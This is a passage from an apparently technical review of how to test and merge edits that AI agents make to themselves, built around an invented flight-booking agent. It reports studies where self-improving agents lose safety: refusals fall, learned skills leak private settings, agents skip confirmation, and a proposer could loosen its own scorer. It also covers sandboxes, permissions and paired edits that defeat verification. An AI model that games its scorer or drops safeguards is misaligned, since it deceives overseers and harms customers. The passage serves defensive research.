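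| Benchmark | Solved cases broken, ordinary gate | Solved cases broken, SAGE | Gain in final score with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA (questions on business documents) | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions answered from search results) | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 6.0 points |
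| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |

SAGE broke fewer solved cases in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. This is partly by design, since the gate rejects edits for breaking cases. The final scores are better evidence. SAGE scored higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing case by case accounted for 6.2 points of that gain, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

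Wang, Xia and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SAGE helps most where the ordinary gate does the most damage. On spreadsheets, SAGE eliminated a regression rate of up to 20% but gained little. It gained more than twice as much on SearchQA, where there were few regressions to prevent.

The paper gives one figure per combination, with no measure of variation between runs, and doesn't state which values of λ, α and τ produced the results. The method requires each task to be scored as either right or wrong. Like PACE, it limits the error in a single comparison, but not across a series of edits.

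### What a score cannot offset

The weight λ sets how many wins it takes to offset a loss. Suppose the agency counts a finished order as a win and an unwanted ticket as a loss, and sets λ to 20 because unwanted tickets are serious. A candidate with 100 wins and one unwanted ticket has a p-value of about 0.044 and passes at the 5% level. If the incumbent solves 200 of the replay tasks, one loss is only 0.5% of them, so any cap above that lets the candidate through. Raising λ increases the number of extra orders needed to offset an unwanted ticket, but enough extra orders can always offset it.

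There is a reasonable argument for accepting this. Every confirmation question delays the booking, and a customer who gives up may lose the fare. No agent is free of errors, and the current version must sometimes mistake a remark for a "yes", so an agency that tolerated no unwanted tickets could not run a booking agent. If the agency refunds mistakes promptly, it might as well estimate their cost and include it in the score.

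This is a good argument about mistakes, but the booking rule itself causes unwanted purchases. The incumbent asks and occasionally misunderstands the answer, while the candidate is instructed not to ask. The customer who pays for an unwanted ticket is also not one of those who save a message, and never agreed to the exchange. The consent step lets each customer decide, and faster service for someone else doesn't replace that.

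The score may count the harm as a win. If it measures completed orders, the candidate gets credit for the ticket that nobody wanted. A larger λ can't correct this, because the scorer has misclassified the case.

Consent should therefore be a pass-or-fail criterion, whatever a candidate's score. Weights suit matters that the agency is entitled to trade off, such as extra messages, slow replies or a clumsy explanation of baggage fees. Setting SAGE's cap τ to zero would not have the same effect, because it would treat a clumsy explanation like an unauthorised purchase. A case can also fail by chance, so some of the 211 rules that the Self-Healing Harness rejected for harming a protected case may have been harmless.

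An absolute criterion, like a protected case, should describe the outcome, not the step. "The agent buys a ticket only if the customer has ordered that flight at that price" allows the narrow version of the rule. But if the airline's policy requires an explicit yes, even the narrow version fails, and good replay results don't entitle the agency to waive that policy.

Replay can show that a candidate breaks such a rule, but not that it never will. If the agency replays 200 price questions and sees no unwanted ticket, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 price questions a week, that would mean up to 15 unwanted tickets.

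It is safer to enforce the rule with a separate program that inspects each tool call before it takes effect and blocks any booking that has no recorded consent. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested a similar guard on agents that had received harmful requests. It lowered the share of runs with an unsafe action by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points across three benchmarks, and the agents kept some of the accuracy that their skills had added. Many unsafe actions probably remained. On household tasks, agents with skills had acted unsafely in 71% of runs on average, so even the largest of these cuts would leave about one run in four unsafe.

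A guard that has to judge danger in general will make mistakes. The booking agency can simplify the guard's task by having customers approve the booking with a button that shows the flight and the fare. An ordinary program can then check that the booking matches what the customer approved, without interpreting the conversation.

### When agents improve and become less safe

The booking rule is an invented case, but researchers have measured the same pattern in working systems. They often call it misevolution, after the paper *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one of the paper's experiments, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds drawing strategies from its own past work on software repairs, which changed only its memory. The researchers tested it with requests for harmful code before and after this learning. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful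 attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of the agent's past actions and the feedback on them. For example, a service agent whose refunds had pleased customers would offer refunds nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well before over what the customer or the business needed. These histories were written to tempt the agent, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

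Newer studies trace harmful behavior from the task where the agent learned it to the task where it appears. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends the project's private settings to an outside address, and save this as the standard method. The agent stores the method as a skill. Many tasks later, someone asks for the project's standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak, which it would not have done without the skill.

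Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a later session that contained only ordinary tasks. Learning raised success on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a ranking by usefulness alone would not have shown the harm.

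SafeEvolve checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. One model marks the unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. This reduced harm in the later session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, though it also removed steps that some ordinary tasks needed. A second version accepts a repair only if the shortened skill still does well on replayed ordinary tasks. It reduced harm nearly as much, by 16 percentage points, and kept the success rate in the later session within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

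An attacker wrote the malicious tasks in that study. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a simulated personal assistant with no attacker, only ordinary pressure to be quick, complete and consistent. One of its four categories of harm, guardrail erosion, closely describes the booking rule. In guardrail erosion, the agent turns urgency, or the wish to finish a job, into a standing permission to skip confirmation or authorisation.

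On the later test tasks, agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the work, compared with 35.7% for agents that had not. They also failed the safety criteria in 43.9% of tests, while the unchanged agents never failed. These failure rates exaggerate the difference because an automated search had looked for tests that the unchanged agent passed and the updated one failed. Across all the test versions the search tried, updated agents failed 32% of the time and unchanged agents 24%. Because the search was looking for failures, these figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use either.

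Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to merge gates. Five models each improved a set of skills over 100 steps on two benchmarks, and the researchers selected revisions based on their performance on harmless validation tasks. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 points on average. Harmful requests were not used in the selection. On those requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action rose by 4.9 points, and every final set of skills was less safe than its starting version.

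The skills contained no harmful instructions, but their better procedures made the agents more capable of doing whatever someone asked. In one example, an agent without skills refuses to microwave a phone, but when given a general procedure for using appliances, it notes the danger and switches the microwave on anyway.

The same study shows why a safety score has to cover actions as well as results. With one of the models, 50 runs became unsafe after the researchers added skills, and in 24 of them the agent never achieved the harmful goal. A score based only on the final result would have missed those 24. If the booking agent tries to buy something without consent and the card is declined, the attempt should still count as a purchase without consent.

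### Static checks and test suites

A static check examines a change without running the agent. For the booking agent, a program could list the files the patch changes, the tools and packages it adds, the addresses it contacts and the credentials it uses, and reject any patch that makes one of these lists longer. This covers the third meaning of "safe" with little effort and gives the same result every time. It can't show whether the change to the confirmation rule is safe, because that change is a permitted edit to a permitted file.

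A test suite goes further by running parts of the agent's code on known inputs and checking the results. Das and colleagues describe a tool that an agent had rewritten to hide private details only on request, although it should have hidden them by default. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning stopped about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools and skills, where the fault can be inside the code. A test could call the rewritten tool without asking it to hide private details and check that it hides them anyway.

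But someone must already have written that test, and most projects' tests predate the agent that edits them. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests miss. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 64 revisions of each of eight modules from the harness of mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent. Some revisions were meant to preserve the module's behaviour, while others contained a plausible mistake, such as storing the result of a function whose output changes over time. Two people checked every revision, which left 253 harmless and 217 behaviour-changing ones.

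The project's own tests rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions and none of the harmless ones. The researchers then generated stronger tests with TeSearch, which plants small faults in the original module, asks a language model for tests that catch them, and searches for a small, strong suite. These suites rejected 59.9% of the behaviour-changing revisions and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the harmless ones. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no language model.

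That uses few enough resources to run on every proposal, but 87 of the 217 harmful revisions still got through. The results also varied a lot by module. The new tests caught 95% of the changes to a module that merges settings, but only 42% of those to the module that calls the language model.

Such a suite treats the old behaviour as correct, so it suits edits meant to make the code faster or tidier without changing what it does. An edit meant to change behaviour will fail some of the tests even when it works as intended. The tests would also miss most of the booking agent's important edits, because those are sentences in an instruction file, which have no output until a model reads them.

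### Improvement without scoring

If checks on code take so little compute, an agent might manage with them alone. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves itself without ever running a candidate on a benchmark task. Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine required a proof for every rewrite, is a co-author. The method, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), works in rounds.

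1. The agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same current version.
3. A program discards any version that doesn't compile, can't load its tools, adds packages against the rules or changes files outside the permitted area.
4. The agent reads the surviving versions and looks for changes that work together, overlap or conflict. It then writes one new version that combines the compatible ones.
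5. A stricter program checks that the new version calls tools in the right order and stops when it should. If it passes, it replaces the current version.

The agent therefore compares versions by reading their code instead of scoring them. In one round, one version of the command-line tool reported whether a command had failed but hung on long outputs, and another handled long outputs but didn't report failures. A benchmark score would have shown which version solved more tasks, but by reading both, the agent could write a tool with both improvements.

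The researchers measured performance only after the process had finished. They compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version partly by its descendants' results. Both Gödel machines used scores from the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. All three systems started from the same agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their success rates are averages over three runs, but the figures for task runs and costs for the two Gödel machines come from one run each.

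| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs used to guide the search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

The two systems that used scores did slightly better on the tasks they had practised on and gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE improved on all three. A variant of ELITE that picked the best of its seven versions by score had results similar to those of the two score-based systems, with 91.7% on the practice benchmark and 62.0% on Polyglot, but it was run only once. This is good evidence that repeated scoring on one set of tasks encourages overfitting, and that a capable model can find real improvements in code by reading it.

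The study doesn't show that an agent can do without a gate. When the researchers removed the two checking programs, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. But the checks establish only that a version runs. In one run, performance fell after two of the five accepted updates, and an agent using this method would not have detected either decline because the process doesn't measure performance.

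The approach also depends on improvements being visible in the code. The confirmation rule would pass both checking programs because it breaks no import and touches no forbidden file. The only other check before it reached customers would be the model's own opinion, and the same model had already thought the rule was a good idea. Ren, Rong and colleagues tested only coding tasks and leave safety to future work. Their method is best seen as a way to produce better candidates, which a gate can then test on fewer tasks.

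### Keeping the proposer away from the scorer

Every check so far depends on the proposer being unable to change it. Suppose the booking agent is looking for edits that reduce failures, and the files it can edit include the script that scores its replays. It could lower the failure count by changing the script to mark every conversation that ends in a booking as correct. The price question that ended in an unwanted ticket would then count as a success. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because any process that keeps whatever scores higher will keep a change that loosens the scoring.

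The replay tasks and the gate's settings need the same protection. Setting λ, α and τ to 1 would turn SAGE back into the ordinary gate, which accepts any change that raises the average. A p-value measures how surprising the recorded wins are, so it can't be used to detect that someone has changed what counts as a win.

Current models exploit weaknesses in scoring when they can. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It was 11.3 hours under one way of scoring cheating and more than 270 hours under another.

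The simplest protection is to keep the scorer, the tasks and the gate outside the sandbox, under an account that the agent can't use. A second protection is to check which files a patch changes. In one run, ELITE's check rejected one of 48 proposals for changing files outside the permitted area.

Hiding some results from the agents helps here too, as it does against overfitting to the replay set. In SEABench, agents see whether they completed a task but never their safety scores, so they can't adapt to the safety scorer.

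If one language model both writes the rules and scores the transcripts, separate files don't guarantee independent judgement. Das and colleagues did all their scoring with Kimi K2.5, which was also one of the three models they tested. Mao and colleagues added a second scorer from a different company and compared its scores with people's labels on 450 transcripts. It agreed with the human majority 93.6% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

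A scorer that never changes will eventually become outdated, and some researchers let it evolve too. Ren, Rong and colleagues mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which revises its evaluation criteria during the search. In such a system, something outside the loop still has to decide whether a new criterion is better than the old one, and for a booking agency that would normally be a person.

### Where a person decides

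A person can't read every edit. The agents in the Self-Healing Harness experiments proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 24 working days. Review is more useful when automatic checks have removed the weak candidates and only certain kinds of change reach a person.

For the booking agency, such changes include any change to a fixed rule, even a new interpretation of what counts as consent, and any request for a permission the incumbent doesn't have. They also include changes to the scorer, the replay tasks or the gate. A change that is hard to reverse deserves closer review than one the agency can undo in a minute.

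Drift needs a different kind of review because it may not be visible in any single edit. Ten rules could each remove one sentence from the conversation and pass their trials, yet together produce an agent that customers find pushy. A person can check for this every few weeks by reading a random sample of recent conversations alongside some from several months earlier. The sample should be random because choosing only low-scoring conversations would miss bad ones that scored well.

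Two studies suggest that people can judge both agent transcripts and code revisions fairly consistently, though not perfectly. The three people who labelled transcripts for Mao and colleagues agreed 93.8% of the time on whether an agent had done harm or completed its task. The two people who checked code revisions for Cheng and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two measures can't be compared directly, and both come from labelling for research, not from people approving live changes.

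The reviewer of the booking rule should therefore see the edited sentence together with the conversations in which the two versions acted differently. A reviewer who saw only "Skip the confirmation question when the customer has already named the flight" might find it sensible, and wouldn't know that a customer who asked what a suitcase would cost had received a ticket.

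## Nested sandboxes and combining several changes

Reviewing one edited sentence at a time works poorly for a larger redesign. Suppose the booking agency wants to replace the confirmation question with a button that shows the flight and the fare. The change needs a new tool, new instructions and a summary screen, and the proposer has three ideas for the screen. The agency can't test these ideas on the live agent because it has no button. It has to build the new booking process in a sandbox first, then try each screen in a nested sandbox that starts from the redesigned files.

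In a nested sandbox like this one, a trial opens its own trials, each of which can merge only into its immediate parent. The best screen is merged into the redesign, and the live files don't change. The redesign must still be compared with the live agent before any customer sees it.

A false merge inside the redesign does less damage than one in the live files, so the inner gates can be looser. But each choice of a screen based on replay tasks also fits the redesign a little more closely to those tasks. The final comparison therefore needs tasks that no inner trial has used.

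Nesting is also useful for testing the procedure that writes edits. If the agency changes the instructions its agent follows when drafting rules, it can't tell from a single booking whether the change helped. It has to have the agent draft some rules under the new instructions and then test each one.

Most edits need neither kind of nesting, and nesting quickly multiplies the number of test conversations. If the agency compares five versions of the drafting instructions, has each one produce ten edits, and tests every edit against the incumbent on 100 requests, it must run 10,000 conversations.

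### How BranchFS nests files

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents an operating-system mechanism for agents that try several approaches at once. The basic unit is a branch, which combines a private view of the files with the processes that use them. An agent forks several branches from one parent, explores in each, and commits (merges) one of them.

They built the part that handles files, the BranchFS filesystem. In the paper, it works as follows.

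1. When the agent opens branches, BranchFS makes the parent read-only, so the starting point can't shift during the trials.
2. Each branch gets a private copy-on-write layer for its changes, like the upper layer of an overlay.
3. When a program opens a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own layer, then in its parent's, and so on up to the original folder. It uses the first copy it finds.
4. When a program deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker called a tombstone in the branch's layer. Like an overlay's whiteout, it hides any copy in an ancestor.
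5. To merge a branch, BranchFS applies its deletions to the parent, then copies its changed files into the parent's layer. The merge is atomic, so no program sees it half done.
6. BranchFS then raises a counter on the parent, which invalidates every other branch that started from it.

In the redesign, a trial of one screen reads the screen's files from its own layer, the new booking tool from the parent's layer, and the unchanged baggage rules from the original folder. A change made in the screen trial needs two merges to reach the live files. The project's page, Multikernel's *BranchFS*, adds that a branch can't merge while it has branches of its own. This rule is sensible for any nested sandbox, because a redesign shouldn't go live while some of its trials are unfinished.

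BranchFS opened a branch in 292 to 317 microseconds, whether the original folder held 100 files or 10,000. Merging took 317 microseconds for a kilobyte of changes, 514 microseconds for 100 kilobytes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. An edit to an instruction file therefore merges in under a millisecond, a negligible time compared with a call to a language model. BranchFS reads files at 19% of an ordinary disk's speed by default and 82% in a faster mode.

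If a folder in a branch is a link to a fixed location elsewhere, BranchFS follows the link to the original files, so changes there are not isolated. A booking agent that reaches its customer notes through such a link would write to the live notes from every branch.

The second part of the design is branch(), a proposed Linux system call that would let a program ask the operating system to start a process in every branch, keep the branches from interfering with each other, and stop the processes in the other branches when one merges. It did not exist when Wang and Zheng evaluated BranchFS, but they later presented a prototype at Open Source Summit 2026. The prototype can create, merge and discard branches, but it doesn't support nesting yet, and the barrier between sibling processes doesn't work yet. For now, an agency can nest the files with BranchFS but has to isolate the processes by other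 means, such as containers. Neither part of the design can undo an email or a remote booking, so the trials still need stand-ins for these.

The booking database also needs branches, and it may be the bottleneck. DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026) reports that existing systems soon ran into caps on active branches, slow branch creation or switching, or slower reads once the history had many branches.

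### The first answer or the best one

BranchFS follows a first-commit-wins rule. Any branch may merge when it succeeds, and the first to merge invalidates its siblings. This suits tasks where any working answer will do. For example, if three branches each try to repair a program and a repair only has to pass the tests, BranchFS can merge the first one that passes without waiting for the others.

The rule is a poor fit for comparing candidates because speed then decides the result, and an edit that makes the agent do less will usually finish its replays sooner. The booking rule that skips the confirmation question would therefore have an advantage over a more careful version. Each extra candidate also adds another chance of a false merge.

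Wang and Zheng's programming library, BranchContext, offers other ways to choose a winner.

| Pattern | What it waits for | What it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Speculate | The first success | The branch that succeeded first |
| Best-of-N | All the candidates' scores | The branch with the highest score |
| Tournament | A series of matches between two branches | The branch that is never eliminated |

Best-of-N removes the advantage of speed, but it still favors candidates that scored well by luck. Suppose eight equally good candidates would each handle 60% of requests correctly in the long run, and the agency scores each on 100 requests. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 67%. The agency should therefore ignore that score and compare the winner with the incumbent on fresh tasks before merging it, since all eight candidates may be worse than the incumbent.

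A tournament lets the agency compare two conversations side by side, which helps when no simple score captures the difference between two summary screens. It needs only seven matches for eight candidates. But one unlucky loss eliminates a candidate, and if the best of the eight has a 70% chance of winning each match, it wins all three of its matches only 34% of the time. With only three screens, the agency can run all of them on the same requests and compare every pair.

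All three patterns keep one branch and discard the rest. If one branch fixes baggage fees and another fixes refunds, the agency probably wants both, but the published design of BranchFS can't combine them.

### Testing the procedure that writes edits

Two systems have measured how well an agent improves its own editing or research procedure by letting each version run a smaller search. The first, *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), stores the editing procedure as a separate skill, called a meta-skill, which describes how to diagnose failures, write candidates, request an independent review and choose which version to keep. Because the meta-skill is also a skill, the agent can apply the procedure to it.

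To score a version of the meta-skill, the system gives the agent several exercises. Each exercise consists of a starting skill, a set of tasks and a limit on the number of candidates. The score on one exercise is the gain

g(m, q) = S(s\*) − S(s₀),

where m is the version of the meta-skill, q is the exercise, s₀ is the starting skill, s\* is the skill the agent ends up with when it follows m, and S is a skill's average score on the exercise's tasks. The meta-skill's overall score is the average gain over all the exercises. A version that raises three starting skills by 10, 4 and 1 points scores 5.

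The agent can rewrite any part of the meta-skill, including how it reviews candidates, but it can't change the scoring. A reviewer independent of the agent also checks that a rewritten meta-skill still requires a review.

On 83 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, agents passed 60.7% of the time with skills written under the improved meta-skill, 55.9% with skills written under the unimproved version, and 56.4% with skills written by people. Improving the meta-skill raised the pass rate by 4.8 points, an encouraging but modest gain equivalent to about four tasks.

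*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that tests rewrites of a research agent that improves other programs. AIDE² ran each rewritten agent on a fixed set of machine-learning and programming tasks with a fixed dollar budget. The agent could see public scores as it worked, but its grade came from private data. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

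AIDE² kept whichever agent had the highest grade so far, so some of the gain could be luck. Srikanth and colleagues checked this on four other benchmarks, where the final agent matched or exceeded the human-developed one. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them, which suggests that the last two accepted rewrites did not improve the agent everywhere.

A better research agent might not be better at improving research agents. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts gains as recursive only if successive changes to the improvement method make later improvement work better. Srikanth and colleagues had one of the agents they discovered write further rewrites. It produced more accepted changes, but they couldn't tell whether it did better than the human-developed agent, because both levels of the search added noise and more runs cost too much.

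The booking agency would face the same noise if it compared two sets of drafting instructions. It can reduce the noise by giving both the same starting conditions. *ReVi* (2026), a system that makes recap videos of novels, gives each editing procedure it compares the same starting editor, past records and search budget.

Another option is to judge the editor by its track record. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the agent that writes edits can also change its own prompt and procedure, and those changes pass through the same gate as any other. Each edit must come with a prediction of what it will fix. The system compares these predictions with the results and uses an editor less often if its predictions keep failing. This takes longer than a dedicated trial but requires almost no extra testing, because the edits have to be tested anyway.

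Skill∞ and AIDE² use their inner searches only for grading. Skill∞ starts each target skill afresh after choosing a meta-skill, and AIDE² keeps the improved research agent but not the programs it wrote during the test. No one appears to have published measurements of the other kind of nesting, in which inner self-modifications merge into a larger redesign that must then pass its own gate. Nor has anyone compared nested trials with the same number of ordinary ones. The case for using nested trials in a redesign is convenience, since the variants have nowhere else to run.

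### Budgets, permissions and when to stop

Zhang and Qu suggest that a dedicated agent decide when to open sandboxes and that the Evolver merge the results. They also propose giving each child branch a small contract that sets its scope, budget, allowed side effects and expected result. For one of the summary screens, the contract might limit the branch to the screen's files and 200 conversations, forbid contact with the outside world, and require a single patch with its test results.

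The candidate under test shouldn't be able to open sandboxes outside such a contract. An agent that could open unlimited sandboxes could repeat a noisy trial until it passed. If child sandboxes share their parent's budget of conversations, opening more of them leaves fewer conversations for each.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are available for testing the redesign. Each of its three screens could get 200, leaving 400 for the final comparison with the live agent. If a screen's trial opens two further trials, they have to share its 200. The conversations for the final comparison need to be reserved from the start, since inner trials can easily use them all up and leave the redesign untested.

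Permissions need a different rule, because two children can share a permission without using it up. *Metis* (2026), a program that controls agents' use of tools, calculates a child's tools as

T(child) = (T(parent) ∩ T(profile) ∩ T(call)) \ D.

The child gets only the tools that its parent has, that its type of agent may use, and that the parent allows for this job. Metis then removes anything on a list of forbidden tools, D. If the redesign can search fares, read customer notes and make test bookings, but allows only fare searches and test bookings for a screen trial, the child running that trial can't read the notes. Each step can only remove tools, so no child can have a tool its parent lacks, however deep the nesting goes.

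Metis also copies the parent's rules to the child but resets the child's record of past refusals, so any safeguard that depends on counting refusals would need a count shared by the whole tree of agents. A separate working copy of the project's files doesn't block a child's access to the network or the parent's credentials, so a short list of tools can't replace the containment described earlier.

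*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) distinguishes copying a sandbox's computation from copying its authority. A hundred sandboxes without live credentials mainly cost money, but every branch that can take an irreversible action adds a chance of harm. The paper therefore proposes that branches share a budget for the probability of harm. If the agency accepts a 1% chance that any of 20 branches will do serious damage, it could allow each branch a 0.05% chance. In practice, giving the inner trials no live authority is simpler, because the agency would struggle to estimate such small probabilities.

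The last management decision is when to stop the search. In Skill∞, the agent may test up to four candidates per skill and can stop earlier if it finds little left to improve. AIDE² had a fixed length and accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A rule that stopped after 20 rejections in a row would have ended the search at step 26 and missed five of the seven accepted rewrites. The agency should therefore set the maximum cost in advance and treat a run of failures as only a weak reason to stop. If an agent may end an individual comparison whenever the results look good, the gate also needs a test that allows for early stopping, such as PACE.

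### Two edits that pass alone and fail together

Two edits can each pass testing on their own and still be dangerous together. For example, suppose a customer asks a booking agent to change a flight. The agent asks for the booking reference and looks up the record. The lookup tool texts a code to the phone number on the record, and when the customer repeats the code, it returns the record marked "verified". Before changing the flight, the agent also asks for the last digits of the customer's passport number.

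The proposer notices that this second check annoys people who have just entered a code. Its first edit changes the instruction file so that the agent skips the passport question after a verified lookup. Its second edit makes the slow lookup tool save each result for an hour and reuse it if the same reference comes up in another conversation.

Ana changes her flight at noon. At half past twelve, a stranger who saw her booking reference in a photo of her ticket asks the agent to move the flight to another day.

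| Version of the agent | Texts a code to Ana's phone | Asks for the passport digits | What happens to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Yes | Yes | The code stops the request |
| First edit only | Yes | No | The code stops the request |
| Second edit only | No, it reuses the noon lookup | Yes | The passport question stops the request |
| Both edits | No, it reuses the noon lookup | No | The agent changes Ana's flight |

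Each edit removes a check that the other relies on. The first edit relies on "verified" meaning verified in this conversation, and after the second edit it no longer means that.

Standard merging tools won't detect the problem. A three-way merge compares two edited versions with their common parent and accepts the changes to any file that differs from the parent in only one version. Here one edit changes the instructions and the other changes the tool, so the files combine without a conflict. A person who reviewed the edits on different days could also approve both.

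Testing the combined version can reveal the problem only if the test includes two conversations about the same booking. The agency normally restores the sandbox before every run, which deletes the saved lookup. The stranger then faces a new code in every replay, and the combined version passes. To test any edit that carries information between conversations, the agency has to replay several conversations in sequence and restore the sandbox only at the end.

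The failure is simple to repair once someone has seen it. The tool can save the record without the "verified" mark, so that each new conversation needs its own code. The repaired version is a new candidate and needs its own trial. The proposer could also have stated its assumption in the first patch, for example "this edit depends on a new lookup in every conversation", so that a reviewer or program could look for later edits that break it.

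Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because eight edits form 28 pairs and many more larger groups. An agency that merges only a few edits a week can avoid most of the trouble by merging them one at a time and testing each against the latest incumbent. This takes one trial per edit, and each trial includes everything merged before it. An agent that writes dozens of edits a day may have to merge them in batches, and if a batch fails, the agency must find out which edits were responsible. Testing each half of the batch separately may not help, because the lookup edit and the passport edit could end up in different halves and both halves would pass.

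### When evidence goes stale

Merging one edit at a time also means that later candidates may have been tested on an outdated version of the agent. Suppose both edits pass on Monday and the agency merges the lookup edit on Tuesday. The passport edit hasn't changed, but its test results are now out of date because they came from the earlier agent, which sent a new code in every conversation.

It is useful to compare the files that changed in the parent with the files that the child used during its trial. The trial of the passport edit ran the lookup tool in every relevant conversation, so if the tool changes, the edit needs another test. Comparing only the files that the two edits changed would miss this. The same fault occurs in databases, where it is called write skew: two transactions read the same data, write to different places, and together break a rule that neither would break alone.

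The check can be too sensitive for an agent, because nearly every conversation loads the instruction file and any change to it would make all earlier evidence stale. The agency can save some work by first rerunning the protected cases and the requests on which the candidate beat the incumbent. If any of those results change, it should repeat the full trial. Edits that affect money or identity should get the full trial regardless.

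Changes outside the files can also make evidence out of date. The company that hosts the language model may update it, the airline may change its policy, or the agency may retire a replay task that decided the result. The risk is particularly high for a nested redesign because it can take weeks. The inner trials all start from the frozen parent, so they can be compared with each other, but the live agent keeps changing. Before the final comparison, the agency has to apply the redesign to the current live files and run the combined version.

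BranchFS, as Wang and Zheng describe it, avoids stale merges by invalidating all the losing branches, because they "operate on stale state". This is reasonable when a branch contains a few minutes of coding, but wasteful when it contains an edit that took 200 conversations to test. The agency can instead resubmit the losing patch as a new candidate on the new parent. The old results can help it decide which patch to try next, but they can't count towards passing.

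The project page describes a different behaviour, in which a branch continues to work after a sibling has merged. This makes it easier to keep both edits, but BranchFS copies whole files when it merges. If two branches have edited different lines of the same instruction file, the second merge would replace the entire file and remove the first branch's edit. Multikernel describes no check for this, so an agency that relies on this version should reapply each patch to the current file instead of merging the old branch.

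### Merging several edits in each round

*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that combines many edits and tests the result again. The system controls a simulated two-armed robot. A language model completes each task by choosing skills from a shared code library, and the system improves the library and the model's instructions without changing the model itself. Because the tasks share skills, an edit that improves how the robot lifts a bottle can ruin how it lifts something else.

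Each round of practice works as follows.

1. The robot attempts 22 tasks five times each, from fixed starting positions, or seeds.
2. The system analyses the failures and writes at most one candidate edit for each of the 17 tasks it may learn from directly. All the candidates start from the same version of the system.
3. It tests each candidate on all 22 tasks with the same five seeds, which takes 110 attempts. A candidate passes if the average success rate rises and no task loses more than one success out of five.
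4. It ranks the candidates that passed and starts with the best. It then tries to add up to eight others, one at a time, with a three-way merge for files that more than one edit has changed. If the files conflict, a coding agent resolves the conflict.
5. It tests the merged system on the same 110 attempts, under the same rule. If the merged system fails, the old version stays in use.

A round with 17 candidates therefore needs 1,870 attempts to test them separately and another 110 to test the merged system, an increase of only about 6%.

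After the system had practiced for 15 rounds, the researchers tested the version saved from each round on ten new seeds per task, for a total of 220 attempts per version. Success rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the last. The best of the other systems they tested, ASPIRE, reached 75.5%. After the researchers adjusted the final version for a physical robot, it also succeeded in all 30 trials on that robot, ten on each of three tasks.

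The largest improvement came between rounds 3 and 4, when success rose from 43.2% to 73.6% after a change to the instructions alone. The new instructions told the model to act on its current estimates instead of repeatedly asking for more observations, so this gain had little to do with combining skills. The later gains came mainly from repairs to existing skills. Over the whole run, the system added 23 skills and made 66 changes to others.

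The total success rate fell only twice, by one success out of 220 each time. But the results for individual tasks show much larger losses at round 6.

| Successes on new seeds | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 12 | Round 13 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-arm lift | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Nut assembly | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Extended cube sorting | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
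| All 22 tasks | 172 of 220 | 171 of 220 | 191 of 220 | 202 of 220 | 209 of 220 |

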